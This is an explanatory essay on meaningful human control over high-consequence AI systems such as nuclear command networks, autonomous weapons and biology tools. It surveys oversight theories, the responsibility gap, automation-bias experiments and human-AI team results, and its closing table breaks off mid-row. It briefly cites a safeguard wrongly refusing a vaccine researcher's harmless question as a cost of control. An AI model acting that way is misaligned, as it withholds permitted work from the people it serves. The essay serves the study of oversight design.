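# Meaningful human control over high-consequence AI systems, and whether it limits the benefits of AI

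## The question and the terms it uses

An air force can use machine learning to predict when a part of a nuclear missile will fail, so that technicians can replace it just before then. It could in principle also build a program that reads warning data and orders the missile's launch. An error in the maintenance program would waste a part or a technician's time, while an error in the launch program could start a nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2025) describes predictive maintenance as a comparatively safe place to gain experience with AI, and notes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as programs that merge readings from many sensors into one picture of a possible attack, or that offer commanders a choice of next moves.

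Meaningful human control over an AI system means that people understand the system well enough, and have enough time and power, to determine what it does and to answer for it. Many governments, companies and researchers want this kind of control over any AI system that could kill on a large scale. Critics reply that it is too slow, too weak or too costly, and that it will hold back beneficial uses of AI. The question is whether people can have both the control and the benefits.

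### High-consequence systems

A high-consequence system is an AI system whose error or misuse could cause mass death or irreversible damage. The term depends on how the software is used, not where it runs, so the maintenance program is not a high-consequence system even though it works on a nuclear missile.

Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI in a nuclear force less risky: mistakes do little harm, businesses are pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, somebody can check the output against known facts, the rest of the system still works if the AI fails, and some mechanism can limit the worst results of a failure. He does not turn these into a score, since they measure different things, and advises policymakers to look at how many a given use meets. Little in the list is specific to nuclear forces, and it works fairly well for other fields with high-consequence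 systems.

Nuclear weapons are one of four such fields. The systems at issue there mostly belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. If a leader believed a false warning, the state could launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack that never happened. AI could also make these weapons safer, for example by flagging worrying items in the records of the people who handle them, because there are too many records for staff to monitor continuously.

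In biology, the worry is mainly misuse. By 2023, people had already begun to use AI to identify dangerous toxins (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). A more capable model could help someone make a pathogen that kills very many people. The same knowledge of molecules and cells helps scientists look for drugs and vaccines.

Critical infrastructure means power grids, water supply and the other networks that daily life depends on. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, warns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that using AI in cyber operations could lead to larger attacks and more severe effects on civilian infrastructure. Defenders can use the same technology. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner wants incentives for defensive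 tools built on the best available models, so that new capabilities reach defenders before they are widely available to attackers.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it misidentifies a target, it can kill people who have no part in the fighting, and many weapons running the same software can repeat the error. However, the ICRC accepts in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that well-designed AI tools for commanders may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Autonomous weapons count as high-consequence systems because deaths are irreversible and armies may come to release such weapons in large numbers. The ICRC (2026) lists swarms among the developments that heighten its concern about losing human control over force. Autonomous weapons fit the definition less well than warheads or pathogens do,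 since a single one will seldom kill as many people.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who build and regulate these systems often describe the human's role by its position in a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects an action and carries it out. The usual definitions follow *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

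Real weapons do not always fit into one class. In 2010, South Korea installed a sentry robot, the SGR-1, for testing along its border with the North. Its sensors can detect a person two miles away by day, but it could not fire until a soldier ordered it to, so a human was in the loop. However, an engineering journal reported that the robot also had an automatic mode. Germany's Mantis guns, which defend bases against incoming shells, detect and engage targets automatically while an operator monitors them. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could override the guns. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets, sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide almost at once for the interception to work. Human Rights Watch classes some weapons that nominally have a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the human supervises them so little.

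Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with or without a human supervisor. The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is equally broad. It includes any weapon that can attack without needing a person, even if a person can stop it. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator makes the decisions about targets and force. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

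A decision-support system recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, and leaves the decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, listing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, while decision-support systems can assist in every phase. Blanchard and Bruun judge that the use of decision-support systems in setting goals is probably still more an aspiration than a practice.

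An error also leads to harm differently in an autonomous weapon than in a decision-support system. Suppose that software mistakes a civilian for a combatant. This is a false positive, a term that also covers a safeguard treating a harmless request as dangerous. An autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision-support system shows the civilian to an officer as a target, and harm follows only if the officer believes the output and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the officer checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make a decision-support system function almost like an autonomous one.

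The same equipment can fall into both categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification has to depend on how a force configures and commands a system, not on the hardware alone.

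The loop terms fit AI agents even less well. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Few of the messages would justify an interruption, but their combined effect could be serious. Baum and colleagues therefore draw on a newer category, the human over the loop, in which a person sets the system's goals and constraints instead of approving or watching each action.

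### Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

We can learn little about how well a person controls an AI system from their position in the loop. Lin imagines a chain in which AI handles every step from satellite data to a confident recommendation, and a national leader then decides. The leader is in the loop but has only the information the AI supplied.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument about British weapons policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note. It described an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step" away, and considered such an attack legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of international humanitarian law (IHL).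 IHL, the law of armed conflict, includes duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, published its reply, *Killer Robots* (2013), that April. The paper pointed out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission, so a promise of "human control" without further detail excludes very little. It called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person would have to start the attack by a positive action; and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later explained that "meaningful" control must amount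 to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

The phrase spread quickly among diplomats. Article 36 brought it to the weapons talks in Geneva in November 2013 with its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Anews reported in November 2026 that the talks' expert group now has a mandate for two more years. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term. It records that many states welcomed the term at a meeting in May 2014, while others thought it needed more work. UNIDIR also noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it was unclear whether humans were meant to control the weapon, certain of its functions or each attack.

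The shorter phrase was easier to apply outside war. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) cites discussions of it for automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and applies it to software that screens job candidates. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) extends it to generative AI, where the issue is what makes a person the author of work produced with a machine. The term came from Article 36. Some years later the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an influential theory of it, and they are sometimes credited with the phrase itself. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits them in its introduction but correctly traces the term to Article 36 further on. It also reports that the term still has no universally accepted definition, so the one given at the start is a choice among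 several.

### What a control can restrict

A control can restrict the development of a capability, who may use it, or what people do with its output. Anderljung and Hazell discuss many such controls in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, including limits on the resources needed to develop a model, on who can access it, and on what they may use it for. Developers can also filter a model's outputs or make them traceable to a user.

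Controls on a model that could help design a toxin can apply at three stages. A government might prevent anyone from developing the model, perhaps by limiting access to the necessary computing power. Alternatively, a company might develop the model and restrict its use, for example by filtering its outputs or through trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the general public. Finally, a control can apply after the user has a design, because they still have to make the toxin. Toner's proposals for biosecurity include closer monitoring and screening of access to key services.

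Most controls on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and infrastructure restrict how people or machines may act on an AI system's output. A state may require a human decision before any action, or an operator may supervise the system and keep a fallback ready. Designers and commanders may also set an operating envelope, meaning the limits of place, time, target or physical condition within which the system is allowed to act on its own.

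What people give up depends on the type of control. A ban on development removes the harmless uses of a capability along with the harmful ones. Restricted access keeps the harmless uses open to people who qualify. A check on action leaves the output available but may delay or prevent what someone wanted to do with it.

### Three answers about the cost

The cost of control is the benefit lost because a control slows, blocks or raises the price of a use of AI. For example, a safeguard might refuse a vaccine researcher's harmless question, or an approval step might delay a repair to a power line. There are three main answers to whether meaningful human control must limit the benefits of AI.

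One view is that human control always reduces the benefit of AI, because people delegate work to machines largely to avoid doing or watching it, and any human check gives some of that work back to them. Baum and colleagues accept something like this for continuous review of an agent's actions, which in their view defeats the autonomy that was the reason for deploying the agent. They do not extend the point to all oversight, and their own proposal is meant to keep control without losing that benefit.

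A more hopeful answer is that human control reduces the benefits of AI only when it is badly designed. Liu and Xu hold that meaningful human control can keep AI in the service of human needs without constraining technological progress, and *What Makes Creation Human?* similarly argues that high levels of automation can coexist with high levels of human control. If this is right, a control that reduces the benefits should be replaced with a better one rather than dropped.

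Control may also be necessary for there to be any benefits, because people will not rely on systems that nobody can correct or answer for. Liu and Xu come close to this position too. They treat controllability as a prerequisite for future AI systems, and argue that if people gave up control completely, responsibility would become unclear and public trust would suffer. This claim is compatible with either of the others, because a control may reduce the benefit of every use of a system and still be the reason anyone is willing to use it.

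## What makes human control meaningful, and the reasons for requiring it

Suppose an air-defence system has picked out an aircraft and will fire at it in thirty seconds. An operator has a working stop button but cannot see the radar track or any other evidence behind the system's choice. The operator is on the loop, but few people would say they control the weapon. Three accounts of meaningful human control explain what this arrangement lacks, and they differ on whether the operator is the only person whose role matters.

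### Three accounts

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from weapons that armed forces already use. They argue that a definition of meaningful human control that rules out uncontroversial weapons cannot capture what is new about autonomy. In 2014, a group of scholars campaigning for robot arms control had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort any attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that even an attack with a thrown rock cannot be aborted once the rock is released.

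They compare two people. One is a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The other sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. Both rely on a signal from a machine. The pilot, however, combines the signal with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful control has three components:

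- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that control is effective.

Human control can be meaningful without a person approving every shot. In 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles or rockets by themselves, because an attack may leave people too little time to respond. Horowitz and Scharre hold that humans still control these systems, since they set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the systems and can turn them off.

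*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts instead from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make a decision no longer their own. The paper adapts this theory by treating an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and derives two conditions for controlling the machine, called tracking and tracing.

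The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It must behave properly even if the facts change, so good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon could pass its trials in the same way, by responding to some feature that happened to separate soldiers from civilians on the test range.

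The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who can understand what it does and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the officers' responsibility, while the officers accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. The responsible person does not have to be present when the harm occurs. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

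*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls tracking and tracing "the standard account". For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant reasons may be those of an operator, a commander, a designer or even a legislator. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful control when nobody supervises the attack itself. It can also do something terrible while under such control. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, both conditions hold, which is why the commander is guilty.

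Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person doing the overseeing. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view an overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores their objections.
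- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. A job so dull that anyone's mind would wander can take this away.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. Someone who must write a report after every override may prefer to let a bad output pass.

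According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and is effective if they also have fitting intentions.

### The operator with the stop button

The three accounts give the following results for the air-defence operator.

| Account | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Fails. The operator can make a conscious choice but not an informed one. |
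| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough information to ensure lawfulness | Fails. The operator cannot tell whether the aircraft is military. |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Tested weapon and trained operator | May hold, depending on earlier testing and training. |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Depends on the system. The operator cannot correct an error they cannot see. |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing | May hold through someone else, such as the commander who activated the system. |
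| Sterz and colleagues | Causal power | Holds. The button works, and thirty seconds is long enough to press it. |
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Fails. The operator does not know whether firing or stopping is more dangerous. |
| Sterz and colleagues | Self-control | Holds if the operator is alert and free to act. |
| Sterz and colleagues | Fitting intentions | Holds if the operator wants to prevent harm. |

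The lack of evidence is a bigger problem than the lack of time. Some fighter pilots have only seconds to decide, and an extra ten minutes would not help an operator with a blank screen. Always pressing stop could also be dangerous, because the aircraft may be about to bomb people on the ground. If the screen showed the aircraft's course, its identification signal and the reason for the system's choice, thirty seconds might be enough for a trained operator. Time would then become the main difficulty, because the operator would have to read and weigh all of this before the system fired.

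Sterz and colleagues would consider this overseer ineffective, whatever anyone else has done. Under the accounts of Horowitz and Scharre and of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the weapon could still be under meaningful control. A well-informed commander may have activated it in a suitable place, under suitable rules, and accepted responsibility for the result. In that case, the control comes from the commander's decision, and the stop button adds very little.

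The accounts also affect whom we should blame if the system shoots down an airliner. Without epistemic access, the operator is not morally responsible for failing to stop the shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An operator who knowingly accepted the blank screen might therefore share the blame, but most of it would fall on the people who designed or approved the arrangement. Lacking a meaningful choice also seems to change how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link to a drone crash than participants who had one.

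### Automation and control as two dimensions

Engineers have often assumed that giving a machine more autonomy means giving humans less control. An influential 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels, ranging from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) still finds a tension between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control, and proposes to ease it by speaking of human "command" instead of "control".

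Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, measures automation and human control on separate dimensions instead of a single scale, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the user chooses the picture and can touch the screen to focus on something else. The automation gives most users more control over the result than they would have with a fully manual camera.

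Shneiderman's most persuasive example is a pump that gives morphine to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could choose the dose from sensor readings, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide, subject to a maximum dose and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses. Shneiderman's preferred design combines the trigger with sensors and machine learning that adjust the dose to the patient, while a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps for failures. This design uses the patient's knowledge of their own pain and prevents an overdose they might not foresee.

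However, the case is harder to make for machines that act faster than a person can follow. Shneiderman himself puts airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons in the region of high automation and low human control, because they leave no time for human intervention. People can still design such systems carefully, test them extensively and monitor their use, and they can decide when to activate a weapon. Whether this counts as a high level of control depends on whether we mean control over the weapon's deployment or over each shot. Shneiderman notes that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, so we cannot settle this by measurement.

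Human control and automation seem to be independent when the person and the machine decide different things. A lift passenger, for example, chooses the floor and the lift does the rest. But if the person and the machine must make the same decision in the same fraction of a second, more control for one means less for the other. Shneiderman's argument therefore refutes the claim that automation always reduces human control, but it does not show that every system can have high levels of both.

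### Responsibility

Many advocates of human control fear that without it nobody will be responsible when a machine does harm. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. We traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, so we cannot fairly hold either responsible. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

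In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war, asking who should answer for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, the commander did not choose the victims, and it makes little sense to blame or punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real accident of this kind from the Iraq War in 2003, when the Patriot system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

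One objection is that people can be responsible for taking a risk whose outcome they cannot predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for what follows. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further, suggesting that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be responsible for the harm. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

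Defenders of the gap argument can reply that a blank check or a war tort gives victims someone to blame or sue, but not someone who could have prevented the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without real control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. They intend the tracing condition to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. A general who signs a blank check without understanding the weapon does not meet this condition, though one who understands the weapon and restricts its use accordingly may well do so. The gap argument therefore gives good reason to require an informed person with authority over each weapon, but it does not establish Sparrow's conclusion that every use of autonomous weapons is unethical.

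### Human dignity

Others object to machines deciding to kill people, even if the machines do it accurately. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the philosopher Peter Asaro derives the requirement for human judgement from rights to human dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. They also cite the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns for the view that some decisions in war, such as weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage, are moral judgements. On this view, people ought to make these judgements even if a machine could make them lawfully, because a machine does not understand what it means to take a life.

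But people already kill each other in war without giving much thought to the individual. An artillery crew may never see the people it shells. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the artillery crew, a rule against it would result in more civilian deaths for the sake of how the decision was made. Sparrow opposed such weapons in an earlier article but acknowledged in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings.

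Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that the artillery crew could have refused to fire, and that an army's existing indifference is no reason to remove the last person who might object. This is a fair point about the crew, but it is less clear that their victims receive any more respect. How to weigh it against additional civilian deaths is a moral question that better engineering will not settle.

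The argument also applies only to decisions to kill people, so it gives no reason to have a person approve the interception of an unmanned missile or a change in the settings of a power grid. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports that Heyns later proposed meaningful human control as a guiding principle for AI in general. That proposal needs some other justification in fields where the AI is not choosing whom to kill.

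### Correcting errors

A more practical reason for human control is that people can catch a machine's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe the hope that people will be better at judging unusual cases and at taking ethical and social norms into account. They also report the objection that developers often build AI systems to outperform the same human experts who then have to supervise them. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may overturn many correct decisions for every error they catch.

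A little arithmetic shows when this happens. Let *e* be the proportion of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the proportion of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the proportion of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors. The review reduces total errors if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify as the machine improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

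One approach is to have people review only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine proceeds by itself. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, this restriction has made the combined decisions of people and machines more accurate.

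The number of errors is also not always the right measure. Wrongly blocking a missile launch during a false alarm drill does much less damage than wrongly approving a launch. If the errors that people prevent are far worse than the errors they add, human review can reduce the expected harm even while it increases the number of mistakes. This assumes that people catch a fair share of the worst errors, but Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed.

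### Democratic legitimacy

Some decisions about AI systems are choices about values and have no technically correct answer. Liu and Xu give the example of whether a self-driving car should put its passengers or pedestrians first in a crash. They argue that society must agree on such priorities and not leave them to programmers. They also note that preferences about these dilemmas differ across cultures, so a single agreement may not suit every country where the car is sold. Similarly, a military must decide how much risk its weapons may pose to civilians.

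However, none of this requires a human operator. A machine can follow a law passed by a legislature, perhaps more faithfully than a person would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated car should obey the traffic rules set by public authority, but not necessarily an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. An operator's veto might even make a system less democratic, since nobody elected the operator.

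The best reply is that laws cannot anticipate every situation, and the public may change its mind once it sees how a system behaves, so elected authorities need to be able to inspect the system, revise its goals and withdraw it from service. This is a form of human control exercised through institutions, and it can be slow. It offers little reassurance about undemocratic states, whose weapons could still meet the tracking and tracing conditions.

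### What would change if machines were more accurate than people

If AI systems came to make fewer errors than people at all of these tasks, error correction would be a much weaker reason for human control. It would still be a reason, because people might notice some errors that machines miss.

The other reasons for human control would mostly still apply if AI systems became very accurate. Someone would still have to answer for the rare wrongful death, and Matthias's problem would remain if the machines were still unpredictable. The dignity argument does not depend on accuracy, although acting on it would mean accepting more deaths if human decisions were the deadlier ones. Democratic legitimacy would matter just as much, because a system is accurate only relative to a goal, and somebody has to choose the goal.

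These reasons also support different kinds of control. The dignity argument supports a human decision close to each use of lethal force, and the need to correct errors supports an informed reviewer wherever review does more good than harm. Responsibility and democratic legitimacy are easier to reconcile with limits set in advance, if the people who set them understand the system and can change it. The responsibility gap alone is therefore not enough to show that a person must approve every action.

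### Is the term too vague to regulate by?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and lead to flawed policies. Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that states agree only that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. If nobody knows what "meaningful" requires, governments can claim that all their weapons comply, and engineers cannot know what to build.

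The usual reply is that the law already relies on similarly vague terms. Drivers must take reasonable care, but no statute lists every way they might fail to. Courts gradually clarify the standard by applying it to particular cases. Sterz and colleagues likewise call the vagueness of their own conditions "an essential feature", because different systems need different oversight. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that ranks university applicants may need only someone who can disregard its recommendations. But Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much oversight is enough in a given context, which is what regulators most need to know.

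The comparison with "reasonable" is sound, but it depends on having someone to interpret the standard. Courts often judge careless drivers but seldom review military targeting decisions, and weapons designers need guidance years before any court could consider their work. More specific criteria can help with both problems. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes assessing a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Horowitz and Scharre's components are also more specific than the phrase "meaningful human control", though someone must still decide what counts as sufficient information.

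Regulators can apply a standard of meaningful human control to clear cases without an exact threshold, even if borderline cases remain disputed. For example, an operator who presses a button without seeing the evidence does not provide meaningful control. Regulators could require a weapon's developer to show what information the operator will have, how much time the operator will have to use it, and who is responsible if the information proves inadequate.

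## Whether people can exercise the control they are given

To stop an error, an officer who reviews a machine's recommendations must notice that something may be wrong, understand the evidence, decide whether to overrule the machine, and intervene before anyone acts on the recommendation. A clear display and a working veto make these steps possible, but people who have both still let errors through.

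In the Iraq War, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid led to a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse. Relying on the machine was the normal way to work, so carelessness by the crews is too simple an explanation.

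People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own opinion. Teaching operators to be more suspicious of machines might have helped over Iraq, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even more likely to fire.

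### Fading attention and lost skill

People tend to get worse at monitoring a task once a machine has taken it over, an effect known as complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. An officer who must answer the radio and write reports while watching a targeting display is therefore less likely to notice a rare mistake.

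A more reliable machine can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So as machines improve, reviewers may have fewer errors to find but become less likely to recognise the ones that remain.

Frequent alarms are not an easy solution, because false alarms often led people to stop using an automated aid in research summarised by *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The paper also distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces: errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. An officer could make an error of omission if a targeting program failed to mark a building as a hospital, since nothing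 on the screen would give the officer a reason to look further.

Reviewers need skill to understand the evidence, and people usually keep a skill by practising it. If a machine handles all the routine cases, its reviewer gets less practice but still has to deal with the strangest cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a theory that people with little experience of a task are more likely to over-rely on automation. If so, a reviewer who has not done the work by hand for years may start to behave more like a beginner. The reviewer may not realise this. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on language models in office tasks, in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

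### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

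People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject but not enough to recognise its difficulties. However, the measure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

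In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as sex, age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than untested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

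The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. It is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials for the cadets are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44% of rounds). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to reject.

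Neither experiment used a real AI system to analyse the pictures. The results show how people react to advice labelled as AI, so better models do not make the findings obsolete. But the results may not predict how an officer would react to a current model's fluent explanations. The set-up also probably made bad advice easier to resist, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, and about half of all recommendations were wrong. An officer who sees the machine's answer first, and has seen it be right hundreds of times, may well accept more errors than the cadets did.

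More recent evidence suggests that the bias persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Designers can reduce this effort by making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to approve it.

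### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Even a reviewer who avoids automation bias can make decisions worse by overruling the machine at the wrong times. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

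On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Statisticians usually consider an effect of this size small. The combination did clearly better than people alone (+0.64), but adding people often did not improve on the results of AI alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study:

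| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
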